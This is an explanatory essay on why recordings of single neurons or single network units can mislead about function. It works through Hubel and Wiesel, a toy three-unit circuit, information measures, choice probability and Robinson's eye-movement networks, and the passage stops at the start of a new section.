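# Why recording individual units does not reveal functional populations: the problem of relevance in brains and artificial networks

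## Single-unit recording and the inference drawn from it

Single-unit recording is a method for measuring the activity of one nerve cell, or neuron, at a time, usually while an animal looks at something, moves or makes a choice. Much of what neuroscientists believe about the division of labour in the brain rests on it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognisers and chatbots, use a close relative of the method: they take one component of a network and look for the inputs that make it active. The word "unit" covers both cases, one neuron in a brain or one neuron or channel in an artificial network. (A channel is a set of identical artificial neurons, each fed by a different patch of the image.)

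In both brains and artificial networks, a recording shows when a unit is active and what it responds to. Researchers usually also want to know which units a behaviour depends on and which of them work together. They have to infer this from the recording, and they seldom write out the inference in full.

### What a recording measures

Neurons signal to one another mostly by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. An extracellular electrode is a fine wire, insulated except at its tip, that sits beside a cell and picks up the small voltage change outside it whenever the cell fires a spike. The tip often picks up several cells at once, so the experimenter uses each spike's shape to assign it to a cell, a step called spike sorting. This produces a list of spike times for each cell, and the number of spikes per second is the cell's firing rate.

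Calcium imaging measures the same activity less directly. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires. Experimenters fill the cells with a molecule that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then film the tissue through a microscope. The glow lasts much longer than the spike, so the film blurs the timing of the spikes, but it can cover thousands of cells and show where each one is. Neither method shows where a cell's spikes go or what effect they have there.

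The classic example of what one can learn this way comes from the visual system. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded from anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light into the cats' eyes. The striate cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. For most cells, they found a restricted area of the retina where light changed the cell's firing, which they called its receptive field. One cell fired weakly to a small spot in the middle of its field, not at all to a large spot covering the whole field, and strongly to a narrow vertical slit. The response vanished when they turned the slit to the horizontal, then returned and quickly reached a maximum as they turned it back towards the vertical.

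They explained this by the layout of the receptive field, which had a long vertical strip where light raised the firing and a flanking region on either side where light lowered it. A vertical slit filled the strip and missed the flanks, but a horizontal slit covered only a little of the strip and a larger part of the flanks, so the two effects cancelled.

Plot the firing rate against the angle of the slit and the result is a tuning curve:

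r(θ) = average number of spikes while the slit is at angle θ ÷ time for which it is shown

Tuning, or selectivity, is how much a cell's firing rate differs between stimuli, actions, or classes of object. One common index divides the difference between the highest and lowest rates by their sum. A cell that fires 20 spikes per second to a vertical slit and 5 to a horizontal one scores 15/25, or 0.6, and a cell that fires equally to both scores 0. The index does not measure what happens after the spikes leave the cell.

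An artificial neuron produces a number, called its activation, instead of spikes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. A researcher can run thousands of labelled pictures through a network, record a unit's activation for each, and average the activations by class, such as dogs or cars. The table of averages is the counterpart of a tuning curve. This measurement is far cleaner than a physiologist's because the researcher can read every unit exactly and repeat the same input at will. If the inference from tuning to role still fails in a network, recording error cannot explain the failure.

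### Codes, populations and perturbations

Suppose a system has to distinguish a cat, a dog and a horse. A local representation has one unit for each animal, so an observer who sees the dog unit fire knows that a dog is present. A distributed representation could use the same three units in pairs: units 1 and 2 for the cat, 1 and 3 for the dog, 2 and 3 for the horse. Each animal is then represented by two units, and each unit helps represent two animals. An observer who records only unit 1 and sees it fire can rule out the horse but can't tell whether the animal is a cat or a dog.

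The distinction between local and distributed codes is not always clear. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, describes a well-known computer model of reading that has one unit for each letter and one for each word. Several letter units represent each word, and each letter unit helps represent many words, so the letter layer passes the usual test for a distributed code. Yet the model is a textbook example of a local one. Roy concludes that the real difference is whether an observer can interpret a unit on its own. It is probably simpler to specify what is being represented, since the letter units are a local code for letters and a distributed code for words.

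Roy's favourite evidence is an experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues (2010), who recorded from epilepsy patients and found, in each, four neurons that responded selectively to four different pictures. They then showed a blend of two of the pictures and let the neurons' firing control which became more visible while the patient concentrated on one. The patients brought up the right picture in 596 of 864 trials. Roy takes this to show that the firing of a single cell carries a meaning. The result does show that the picture was decodable, meaning that an outside observer, here a computer, could identify it from the recorded activity. Decodability differs from readout, the operation by which downstream units turn a group's activity into their own activity or into behaviour. The experimenters supplied their own readout, so the result leaves open whether other neurons in the patient's brain read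 those cells in the same way.

A functional population is a set of units that together perform a function. Its members need not respond alike or lie close together. When the elbow bends, some neurons in the spinal cord excite the biceps while others inhibit the cells that drive the triceps. An experimenter who sorted cells by which muscle they affect would separate these two groups, even though the movement requires both. Yuste (2015), in *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*, argues more broadly that groups of neurons can form physiological units with properties that emerge only from the group.

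The joint activity of a group of units at one moment can be represented as a point in activity space, which has one axis for each unit. Three neurons firing at 10, 2 and 7 spikes per second sit at the point (10, 2, 7). A readout can be as simple as a weighted sum. With weights 1, −1 and 0, the sum is 8, and the third neuron has no effect on it at any firing rate. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, describe a case where this geometry suggested a new measurement. In a visual area of the monkey brain, the direction of the line from the origin to the point reflects which object the animal is looking at. Andrew Jaegle and colleagues found that the length of that line predicted how well the animal would later remember the object. The length depends on all the recorded neurons, including those tuned to other objects, which an experimenter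 studying one cell at a time would have had little reason to include.

Everything described so far is observation, whereas a perturbation changes activity experimentally, such as by silencing, stimulating or destroying cells. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes an example that combines recording with perturbation. Researchers recorded about 150 neurons in the isolated nervous system of a leech and found a direction in activity space that predicted whether the system would produce swimming or crawling, earlier than any single neuron did. They then picked out cells that contributed strongly to that direction. Electrically stimulating one of these cells biased the outcome towards crawling. The recording identified the cell as a candidate, and the stimulation showed that its activity could affect the behaviour.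 Relevance here means what a unit's activity contributes to producing a given behaviour, as opposed to its correlation with that behaviour.

### Why single cells won, and the older rival

Single-unit recording earned its reputation by revealing organisation that was not visible in the anatomy. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, noted that the method had already done this for touch, and they set out to do the same for vision. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, then sorted most cells in the monkey into three classes, with properties very like those in the cat. Hubel and Wiesel received the Nobel Prize in 1981, and Robertson (2009), in *A celebration of the 50th anniversary of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's* 1959 paper, credits that paper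 with a revolution in the understanding of visual processing.

Other laboratories were finding similarly specific cells. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each responded to a different pattern of light in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled being sceptical at first, but he came to describe such cells as performing "feature extraction". This phrase goes beyond the observation that a cell fires when a pattern appears, because it implies that the cell's job is to extract the pattern for the rest of the brain to use.

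In 1972 Horace Barlow made the claim a general thesis in his paper *Single Units and Sensation*. He proposed that each percept corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, rather than a single cell, and that each of these neurons stands for a pattern of events about as complex as the things we have words for. On this view, a high firing rate means high confidence that the neuron's pattern is present. Barlow called this a neuron doctrine, after the older anatomical doctrine that the brain consists of separate cells. If he was right, recording cells one by one was studying perception at the correct scale, which gave experimenters a strong reason to continue.

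Hebb (1949) had already proposed the rival idea in *The Organization of Behavior*. He began from patients who had lost large parts of their brains and seemed little affected. One man scored an IQ of 160 or more after surgeons removed a prefrontal lobe, and a woman scored 115 after losing the entire right half of her cortex. Hebb was still sure that such patients had defects, and he thought it important to find them. He proposed that any stimulation that recurs often enough slowly builds a "cell-assembly", a diffuse set of neurons in the cortex and deeper structures that can act briefly as a closed system. One assembly sets off another, and the sequence is a thought. Hebb wrote that the theory does not make any single cell or pathway essential to any habit or perception.

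The surgical cases do not establish any of that. They show that standard intelligence tests can miss a great deal of damage, and Hebb explained them by proposing that concepts, once formed, survive injuries that would have prevented their formation. He did, however, give researchers a different target, the cell assembly. If assemblies exist, an electrode in one cell records a fragment of a group whose other members may be far away, and losing that cell may have no measurable effect. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020) suggests that the assembly may have been Hebb's most important idea, although authors cite him more often for his rule about how connections between neurons strengthen. For decades nobody could record enough cells at once to test the assembly idea properly.

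### Which cells get into the sample

Hubel and Wiesel recorded several hundred units for their 1959 paper but based its findings on 45, because a proper study of one cell took between two and nine hours. They acknowledged that the sample was small and that their electrodes might have missed smaller cells and cells that stay silent when nothing drives them, since an experimenter lowering an electrode through tissue finds a cell by its spikes.

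Experimenters also selected which neurons to study. Urai and colleagues recount that when researchers could record only one cell or a handful, they usually chose neurons that responded strongly to whatever they had decided to vary, such as the contrast or motion of a pattern. In *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint about research on the parietal cortex, an area involved in guiding movement. They say that many past papers presented the rare cells that responded to only one thing as representative.

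Recordings that don't select cells for their responses give some idea of how much such selection matters. Nicholas Steinmetz and colleagues recorded about 30,000 neurons across the brains of mice that were judging where a striped pattern appeared. Only about 18% of the cells in V1 responded to the stripes. An experimenter who skipped every cell that failed to respond would have reported a sample in which all the cells responded. A second survey, which Urai and colleagues compare with the first, used a wider range of images and found receptive fields in up to 70% of V1 cells. So "unresponsive" often means only unresponsive to the stimuli tested. Even 70% may be too high for the tissue as a whole, because spike sorting favours cells with large or frequent spikes. Saskia de Vries and colleagues used the same images as the second survey while recording about 60,000 neurons with calcium imaging,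 and many of the neurons responded to none of the images.

New instruments have removed much of the sampling bias. Current probes carry up to about 10,000 recording sites, and experimenters can image activity cell by cell across the whole brain in the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* and the larval zebrafish. But even with a complete record of activity, researchers must make the same inference from activity to function as they did with one electrode.

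### The inference in four steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The unit responds to X.
2. So the unit's job is to detect, represent or produce X.
3. Units with the same response form a population, and the population has that job.
4. When a behaviour involves X, it uses that population.

For the cat, X might be a vertical edge. The argument is then that a cell that fires to vertical edges is a vertical-edge detector, that all such cells make up the system for vertical edges, and that the cat relies on this system to tell a vertical bar from a horizontal one. This was close to the standard view, though few people would defend it in so simple a form. Vaccari and colleagues describe a tradition in which researchers held that a neuron's receptive field "defines its function" and concluded directly that a population must divide into groups of specialised cells.

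Each step can fail while the others hold. A cell may really respond to X and still be poorly described by that response. Vaccari and colleagues note that some neurons may appear selective only because they were insufficiently tested, and would show mixed selectivity (tuning to several variables or their combinations) in a richer task.

Even a perfect description of a cell's response can leave its function unknown. In the 1959 paper, nine of the 45 cells responded to either eye, and stimulating matching parts of the two fields together produced a stronger response than stimulating one. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that these cells might help objects at the same distance as the one the animal is looking at to stand out in depth, or might help steer the two eyes so that they converge on a target. The recordings fitted both explanations. A signal may also have no function of its own. An observer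 can decode how much an animal values an option from activity in many brain regions, but Ebitz and Hayden think it just as likely that this activity is a by-product of the computations that produce the choice.

Grouping cells by their responses carries a separate risk of error. Two cells with identical tuning to vertical edges may send their spikes to different areas, one that recognises shapes and one that moves the eyes, and their tuning curves would not show the difference. Cells with different responses can also work together on one function, as they do in controlling the elbow.

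Finally, a population may do what its tuning suggests without being necessary for the behaviour. Hubel and Wiesel cite a 1937 experiment in which cats kept some ability to tell brightnesses apart after their striate cortex was removed on both sides. Richard Jung and his co-workers found that diffuse light drove about half the units in this area, which might suggest that cats use those units to judge brightness. If the units were cortical, the 1937 result shows that cats can do at least part of the task without them. Hubel and Wiesel suspected that many were incoming fibres, in which case the inference fails earlier, because those recordings were not from cortical cells. An intact cat may still use its cortex to judge brightness.

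## Four meanings of relevance to a behaviour

Researchers who call a neuron relevant to a behaviour may mean any of four things. The neuron may be active during the behaviour. Its activity alone may help an observer guess the stimulus or the animal's choice. Its activity may help the observer when combined with that of other neurons, even if it is uninformative alone. Or its activity may contribute to the behaviour, so that changing the activity would change what the animal does.

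Only a unit's contribution to the behaviour counts as relevance in the strict sense. Experimenters can establish the other three claims from a recording and may be tempted to treat them as evidence of that contribution.

### A circuit with three units

A circuit small enough to check by hand shows how far the four claims can come apart. On each trial a stimulus s is +1 or −1, with equal probability. Background noise n also varies from trial to trial, following a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, whatever the stimulus. Three units respond as follows, with negative values standing for firing below a neuron's usual rate:

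unit 1 = s + n

unit 2 = n

unit 3 = s

The behaviour is a choice c, which depends on the difference between units 1 and 2:

c = sign(unit 1 − unit 2) = sign(s + n − n) = s

The choice is therefore correct on every trial. Unit 2 works like a second microphone that picks up only the hum of a room. Subtracting its signal from the first microphone's leaves the voice. Unit 3 has no connection to the choice.

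An experimenter recording one unit at a time would probably pick out unit 3 and discard unit 2. Unit 3 takes a different value for each stimulus, with no overlap. Unit 1 is higher on average when s is +1, but the noise often hides the difference. Unit 2 behaves identically for both stimuli, so it has no tuning.

We can now silence each unit in turn by holding its output at 0. Silencing unit 3, the best-tuned unit, changes nothing. With unit 1 silenced, the choice depends only on the noise, so accuracy falls to 50%. With unit 2 silenced, the choice is the sign of s + n. When s is +1, this is correct if n is above −1, which is half a standard deviation below its mean. A Gaussian variable exceeds that point about 69% of the time, and by symmetry accuracy is the same when s is −1. Silencing the untuned unit therefore lowers accuracy by about 31 percentage points.

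The drop in accuracy from silencing a unit depends on the rest of the circuit. If unit 1 is already silent, accuracy is already at chance, so silencing unit 2 does not lower it further. Shapley values account for this by averaging a unit's effect over the different combinations of other units that might be present.

### Information alone and together

Mutual information puts a number on how informative a unit is. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before anyone has seen a response:

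H(s) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Two equally likely stimuli have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between the stimulus and a response r is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing r:

I(s; r) = H(s) − H(s | r)

H(s | r) is the uncertainty about the stimulus that remains once the response is known. Mutual information is 0 when the response and the stimulus are independent, and it equals H(s) when the response always identifies the stimulus. In the example, unit 3 carries 1 bit about the stimulus, unit 1 about 0.16 bits and unit 2 none.

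Units 1 and 2 together carry the full 1 bit, since subtracting one from the other gives s exactly. Unit 2 therefore adds about 0.84 bits to unit 1, although it carries no information alone. It adds nothing to unit 3, because unit 3 already determines s. Whether a unit is jointly informative depends on which other units the experimenter includes. An experimenter who had discarded the untuned cells would miss the pair formed by units 1 and 2.

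### Bringing the choice into the statistics

Mutual information with the stimulus does not involve the choice, so it can't distinguish information that the animal uses from information that it doesn't. Checking that the same activity also predicts the choice is not enough, as *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception* (Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows with a pair of neurons. Both fire their first spike early when the animal sees green and late when it sees blue, so the sum of the two spike times distinguishes the colours. Suppose that the downstream cells have no information about when the stimulus appeared and can only compare the neurons with each other, so the choice depends on the difference between the spike times. The spike times then carry information about both the stimulus and the choice, but they don't help the animal choose correctly, because the difference is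 unrelated to the colour.

Panzeri and colleagues therefore propose intersection information, which concerns sensory information that also informs the choice. Their simplest version needs a decoder, a rule that guesses the stimulus from the response. Call its guess ŝ. The measure is the probability that the decoder and the animal are both right on the same trial:

II = P(ŝ = s and c is correct)

An experimenter compares this with the chance level, P(ŝ = s) × P(c is correct), the value expected if the decoder's successes were independent of the animal's.

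Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, replace this with a quantity in bits that does not depend on a particular decoder. It uses shared information, SI, meaning information about one variable that is available from either of two others:

I_II(s; r; c) = min{ SI(c : {s; r}), SI(s : {r; c}) }

The first term is the information about the choice that is available from either the stimulus or the response. To calculate it, Pica and colleagues take the largest value of I(s; r) − I(s; r | c) across all joint distributions that preserve the observed relations between stimulus and choice and between response and choice. The second term is the equivalent for information about the stimulus. They take the smaller of the two terms, which ensures that a response unrelated to the stimulus scores 0. The result cannot exceed the information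 shared by any two of the three variables.

For unit 3, the stimulus, the response and the choice coincide on every trial. Each pair shares 1 bit, and intersection information is also 1 bit, the maximum possible. In fact, if the choices are always correct, c is just another name for s, and the measure reduces to I(s; r) for every unit:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the stimulus, alone | 0.16 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
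| Intersection information | 0.16 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Accuracy after silencing | 50% | 69% | 100% |

The decoder-based version is less misleading here. Unit 3 scores 1, but the chance level is also 1 (1 × 1), so these trials provide no evidence either way.

Unit 2 presents a different problem because its intersection information is 0, yet the circuit loses 31 points of accuracy without it. Pica and colleagues write that features with zero intersection information "cannot contribute to task performance", and they recommend the measure for ruling out candidates. The mistake is to rule out units one at a time, because units 1 and 2 together score the full 1 bit and an experimenter who tested the pair would not miss unit 2. Panzeri and colleagues allow for "permissive" populations, which affect performance without supplying sensory information, and they give attention as an example. Unit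 2 fits that definition, although its role is more specific than attention's because it removes the noise that hides the stimulus in unit 1.

No statistic computed from the recordings can show whether the choice depends on unit 3. Suppose someone rewires the circuit so that the choice is the sign of unit 3's activity, and changes nothing else. The stimulus, all three activities and the choice are the same as before on every trial, so the two circuits produce identical recordings. But silencing unit 3 now reduces accuracy to chance, and silencing units 1 and 2 has no effect.

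### What error trials add

Animals make mistakes, and experimenters usually make a task hard enough to ensure it. Errors are useful because they separate the choice from the stimulus. Suppose unit 3 has noise of its own, with standard deviation 1, so that it indicates the wrong stimulus on 16% of trials. The circuit would err on exactly those trials if the choice came from unit 3, but on none if it came from units 1 and 2, so a recording would now distinguish the two wirings.

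Pica and colleagues applied this reasoning to 299 cells in the touch area of the rat cortex. The rats had to tell textures apart with their whiskers and were right on 76.9% of trials. The timing of spikes and the number of spikes carried similar amounts of information about the texture, around 0.009 bits per cell, but timing had more intersection information (0.007 bits, against 0.003 for spike number). Pica and colleagues conclude that the rats use timing more efficiently, but acknowledge that the measure cannot distinguish activity that transmits the information from activity that merely correlates with it.

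Choice probability is an older measure, and it removes the stimulus from the comparison altogether. Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, recorded from MT, a visual area of the monkey cortex where most cells prefer one direction of motion. The monkeys watched a field of dots, some drifting together and the rest moving at random, and looked towards one of two targets to report the direction of drift. With weak motion, a monkey chose sometimes one direction and sometimes the other for the same strength and direction of motion. Britten and colleagues sorted the trials for each such stimulus by the monkey's choice. They then calculated

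CP = P(r_pref > r_null | s)

where r_pref is the cell's firing rate on a random trial when the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction, and r_null is its rate on a random trial when the monkey chose the opposite one. A value of 0.5 means that the firing does not predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly.

Across 299 cells, the average choice probability was about 0.55, and cells fired roughly 7% more before a choice in their preferred direction. The effect was small but real, and it shrank or disappeared when a change in the task made the cell's directional signal less informative. Britten and colleagues considered the results consistent with the monkeys pooling signals from many MT cells to make their decisions.

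Calculating choice probability also requires errors. Britten and colleagues calculated it only for stimuli with at least three correct and three incorrect decisions. It is undefined in the original three-unit circuit, because each stimulus leads to only one choice.

Adding errors does not always help, and it matters where they come from. Return to the original noiseless unit 3, and suppose that fresh noise e, with standard deviation 1, enters after the subtraction:

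c = sign(unit 1 − unit 2 + e) = sign(s + e)

Accuracy falls to 84%. For a fixed stimulus, the errors now depend only on e, which no unit carries, so all three units have a choice probability of 0.5, including the two that drive the choice. Unit 3 still has about 0.37 bits of intersection information, the most any unit could have, because that is all the information the stimulus and the choice share. These errors also do not distinguish the wirings, since a choice made from unit 3 plus e would produce the same statistics.

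Choice probability can also mislead in the opposite direction, by being high for a unit that has no influence on the choice. If we remove e and cut the connection from unit 2 to the choice but leave unit 2 active, c is the sign of unit 1 alone. With s fixed at +1, the circuit chooses correctly when n is above −1 and wrongly when it is below. Unit 2 is n, so its activity predicts every choice and its choice probability is 1, compared with 0.5 when it drove the behaviour.

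This is an extreme form of a well-known problem with real neurons, whose activity fluctuates together. *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements* describes how cells that play no part in a decision can have significant choice probabilities purely because they correlate with cells that do. One response is to measure the correlations and correct for them. *Inferring decoding strategies from choice probabilities in the presence of correlated variability* (Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues, 2013) derives the mathematical relation between choice probabilities, correlations and each neuron's readout weight, and shows how to infer the weights within a standard model of decisions.

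The correction works only if the neurons fluctuate independently enough. In the three-unit circuit, units 1 and 2 fluctuate identically for any fixed stimulus, so a choice probability of 0.5 implies only that their weights add up to 0, which would be true if the weights were 1 and −1 or if both were 0.

Errors also don't show the direction of influence. Sensory cells may predict a choice because they feed the decision, or because the developing decision sends signals back to them. Britten and colleagues found that the association appeared within 50 milliseconds of the start of the response. Feedback from a finished decision can hardly explain such an early start, but feedback from an expectation the animal had before the trial might. They also found that cells more sensitive to weak motion tended to predict choices better, as expected if the decision relied on them most. But *Task-induced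 neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* derives the same pattern from feedback of the animal's beliefs.

Researchers disagree about how much feedback contributes to choice probability. *Can Serial Dependencies in Choices and Neural Activity Explain Choice Probabilities?* cites work that attributes nearly all of choice probability to feedback, but reports that earlier choices account for no appreciable part of it. This could mean that feedback is negligible, or that earlier choices affect the decision by a separate route that the feedback does not reflect.

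A unit's errors can match the animal's perfectly even if the unit plays no role in the behaviour. Suppose unit 3 receives a copy of s + e, the final signal before the choice in the circuit with late noise. It will be wrong whenever the circuit is wrong, so its choice probability will be 1, but silencing it will not change the choice. Panzeri and colleagues illustrate the same situation with two neural signals, one of which informs the choice while the other only receives a copy. Statistics may separate the signals if the experimenter records both and they differ enough, but if the recording misses the true source, only an intervention can show that the copy has no effect.

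An experiment by Daniel O'Connor and colleagues, which Panzeri and colleagues discuss, shows what intervention can add to recording. Mice used their whiskers to locate a pole, and both the rate and the timing of spikes in the touch cortex carried information about the pole's position and the mouse's choice. O'Connor's team then used light to activate cells there when the pole was out of position. Imposing a suitable firing rate made the mice report a pole that wasn't there, but adding timing information made them no more likely to do so. The recordings alone couldn't settle whether the mice used rate or timing, and the intervention favoured rate. This doesn't contradict the result from the rats, because telling textures apart is a different task, and nobody had yet run the corresponding intervention on it.

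### When activity counts as a representation

Neuroscientists often go from saying that activity is informative about a stimulus to saying that it represents the stimulus, which usually implies that the brain uses the information. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) separate the evidence behind such claims into sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They present these as dimensions for describing evidence, so activity need not score highly on all four to count as a representation. In their notation, s is the feature of interest, r is the neural response and n is any other feature, such as the background noise in the three-unit circuit.

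Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes:

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Unit 3 scores 1, unit 1 scores 0.16 and unit 2 scores 0. Relevance in this sense means that the activity r is informative, either alone, if r is the activity of one unit, or jointly, if r is the activity of a group. Researchers often use a decoder's accuracy to approximate how informative the activity is, including when they probe language models.

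Specificity divides the same information by the variability of the response:

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

A response is specific if it changes mostly when s changes. Unit 3 again scores 1, but unit 1 has low specificity because most of its variation comes from the noise. The exact figure for unit 1 depends on the size of the bins used to divide its continuous activity. A neuron with mixed selectivity is specific only to the combination of features that drives it.

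Invariance measures whether another feature affects the response once s is fixed:

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

For unit 1 this is 0, because the noise accounts for all the variation that remains when the stimulus is fixed. Unit 3 does not depend on the noise, but the formula is undefined for it because it has no remaining variation to divide by.

Specificity and invariance help settle what the activity is informative about, which is often the harder question, but they do not establish a further kind of relevance. Pohl and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to eat an apple. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and the unripe ones green, a neuron that responds to colour will appear to signal ripeness. An experimenter can expose the mistake by comparing ripe and unripe apples of the same colour, but only if they think to include colour in the analysis.

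Functionality means that the brain uses the information that the response carries about s. Pohl and colleagues define it causally. Of the four dimensions, only functionality supports the claim that activity contributes to behaviour. Their apple example includes a brain area that picks up activity spilling over from the true representation of ripeness. That area carries information about both the apple and the decision to eat it, but it has no effect on the decision. Unit 3 also has no function, despite its perfect sensitivity score.

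They suggest testing functionality by intervening on the response and checking whether the information about s available downstream changes. Unit 2 passes this test, since silencing it cuts the information that the choice carries about the stimulus from 1 bit to about 0.11. But unit 2's activity is the same for both stimuli, so it would be odd to say that it represents the stimulus. Units 1 and 2 together are the better candidate, since they have a sensitivity of 1 and drive the choice.

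## Tuning compared with function in systems that are fully known

The three-unit circuit is artificial and so small that one unusual unit can determine the result. Larger systems give a fairer test of inferring a unit's function from its responses, provided the functions are already known. Researchers have tried this with small networks that control a simulated eye, a network that works out the shape of a surface from its shading, and the microprocessor from an early games console. In each case they could examine the units as a physiologist would, then compare the obvious conclusion with what the system does.

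### Mixed signals in the control of the eyes

Most networks have hidden units, which sit between the input and output units. Their nearest equivalents in the brain are interneurons, which pass signals from some neurons to others. Robinson (1992), in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function*, argued that hidden units contain only "bits and scraps of signals", which give little hint of what the network does and no information about how its units do it. He noted that engineers use neural networks to control systems too complex for conventional methods, and that examining the hidden units one by one would defeat the purpose, yet neurophysiologists spend their careers examining individual neurons. He thought it futile to try to explain any real neural network cell by cell, and suggested that researchers may have to settle for understanding the brain at a higher level.

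Robinson took his examples from eye movements, which ought to be an easy case. *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, a shorter paper of his, explains why. Opposing eye muscles never contract together and the load on them never changes, so a single equation relates the firing of a motoneuron (a neuron that drives a muscle) to the position and velocity of the eye. No such equation exists for a limb. The semicircular canals, the inner-ear organs that sense head rotation, signal velocity by raising or lowering a background rate of about 100 spikes per second. This keeps the cells' firing rates well above zero and makes the signals further along close to linear. Physiologists also know what each part of the system is for. Robinson reasoned that if single cells are hard to interpret even here, they will probably be harder to interpret in a more complicated system.

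One of his networks deals with three commands that arrive near the motoneurons, each specifying a velocity for the eye. One comes from the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which turns the eyes against a movement of the head to keep the view steady. Another produces saccades, the quick jumps from one target to the next, and the last produces smooth pursuit of a moving target. An engineer would draw three arrows meeting at the motoneurons. But physiologists who record from cells in the region find firing rates of this form:

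R = R₀ + r_p E_p + r_v E_v + r_s E_s

R₀ is the background rate, and E_p, E_v and E_s are the velocities commanded for pursuit, the vestibular reflex and saccades. The coefficients r_p, r_v and r_s vary seemingly at random from cell to cell. Thomas Anastasio and Robinson started a network with random connections and trained it to combine the commands. Its hidden units ended up with the same kind of mixture.

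Three invented cells show how such mixtures can work. The table gives their coefficients, leaving out the background rate:

| | Pursuit | Vestibular reflex | Saccade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Cell B | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A motoneuron that adds the three cells together receives every command at the correct strength, but cell B fires less when the pursuit command rises, which is the opposite of the change required in the motoneuron. Cell C looks like a pure vestibular cell, but if another neuron adds only A and C, the vestibular terms cancel and that neuron receives only the pursuit command. Cell C's function there is to remove the vestibular signal that A carries, although its tuning is the same as before. The behaviour does not determine the tuning either, since three cells that each carried one command could give the motoneuron the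 same input.

Robinson found similar scatter in a network for the vertical part of the vestibulo-ocular reflex. The hidden units' preferred axes pointed in various directions, as did those of real neurons. In the standard mathematical description, the reflex converts signals from the canals' coordinates into those of the muscles, so an interneuron should respond best to rotation about an axis somewhere between the two. Robinson doubted whether it was meaningful to ask which coordinate system a particular cell was working in.

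His last example concerns how the eye stays in place after a movement. The commands specify velocity, but the muscles also need a signal for position. To a good approximation, the signal m that they need is

m = E + T × (dE/dt)

where E is the position of the eye and T is a constant that reflects how sluggishly the eye responds. The brain has to obtain E by adding up the velocity command over time, which is integration. Robinson's trained network did this with hidden units that all carried both velocity and position, in different proportions, much like the neurons that he recorded. Engineers can draw the calculation with a feedforward path or with a feedback loop and get exactly the same output. The trained network contained both, so he suspected that it made no sense to ask which diagram was correct. Here the function was known precisely, and it still gave little idea of what an electrode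 would find.

These networks support a narrower conclusion than Robinson's. They show that a cell's mixture of signals is a poor guide to the network's function, but they don't show that the cell's contribution is impossible to find. In the table, anyone who knows which cells' signals the motoneuron adds up can calculate exactly what each cell contributes.

### The replies to Robinson

In one of the commentaries published with Robinson's article, *Nonlinear dynamical systems theory and engineering neural network*, Tsuda (1992) objected that Robinson had left out timing. Some cells in V1 respond to every orientation at first and become selective later, while others change their preferred orientation during the response. The pattern of a cell's spikes over time can also carry several properties of a stimulus. A cell whose average firing rate looks jumbled may therefore be sending separable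 signals. The objection is reasonable, though Tsuda expected one cell to carry only a few signals this way and agreed that a complete code would need the network.

Eberhard Fetz, who studied the control of limb movements and had written a companion article in the same issue, gave a more direct answer in *Saving the baby*, his reply to his own commentators. He shared Robinson's doubts about reading a cell's function from its responses, but he considered single-unit recording essential. He proposed training a network on the animal's task and looking for hidden units that behave like the recorded neurons. A modeller can demonstrate a hidden unit's function by tracing its connections, whereas an experimenter is only guessing at the function of a neuron in an animal.

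Fetz also had a better account of "rogue" cells, whose activity seems wrong for the movement. Robinson had suggested that cells with appropriate activity outnumber them. Fetz thought that the inappropriate parts of the rogue cells' activity might cancel, leaving a useful contribution. Cell B in the table is such a rogue. Without it, the motoneuron would receive twice the proper pursuit command and neither of the other two commands.

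John Kalaska and Donald Crammond, two of the commentators, objected to this remedy because a modeller who searches the hidden units for familiar-looking responses can pick out the ones that match, just as an experimenter can pick out well-tuned neurons. Fetz replied that researchers should check that both the neurons and the hidden units are typical of those involved in the task. This check deals with the selection but not with a larger problem, which is that a hidden unit and a neuron can respond alike without having similar outgoing connections. Assuming that their connections are similar brings back the inference from response to function that the model was supposed to replace. Still, the model provides a hypothesis about the neuron, which the recording alone cannot do.

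Albert Fuchs and colleagues disagreed with Robinson, arguing that in the eye-movement system, firing has a robust relation to movement even several connections away from the motoneurons. Fetz accepted that such cells exist but said that this tidy picture comes from ignoring cells with more complicated combinations of signals.

He also described a case in real muscle where the function is known. Motor units, each consisting of one motoneuron and the muscle fibres it drives, produce force. Each unit starts firing only above a certain force, and its firing rate then levels off, so the rate is a poor guide to total force. Some neurons in the cortex and midbrain that act on the motoneurons follow a steady force much more closely, over a wider range. Ranking all these cells by how well they are tuned to force would therefore put the motoneurons that drive the muscle near the bottom.

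### Edge detectors that measure curvature

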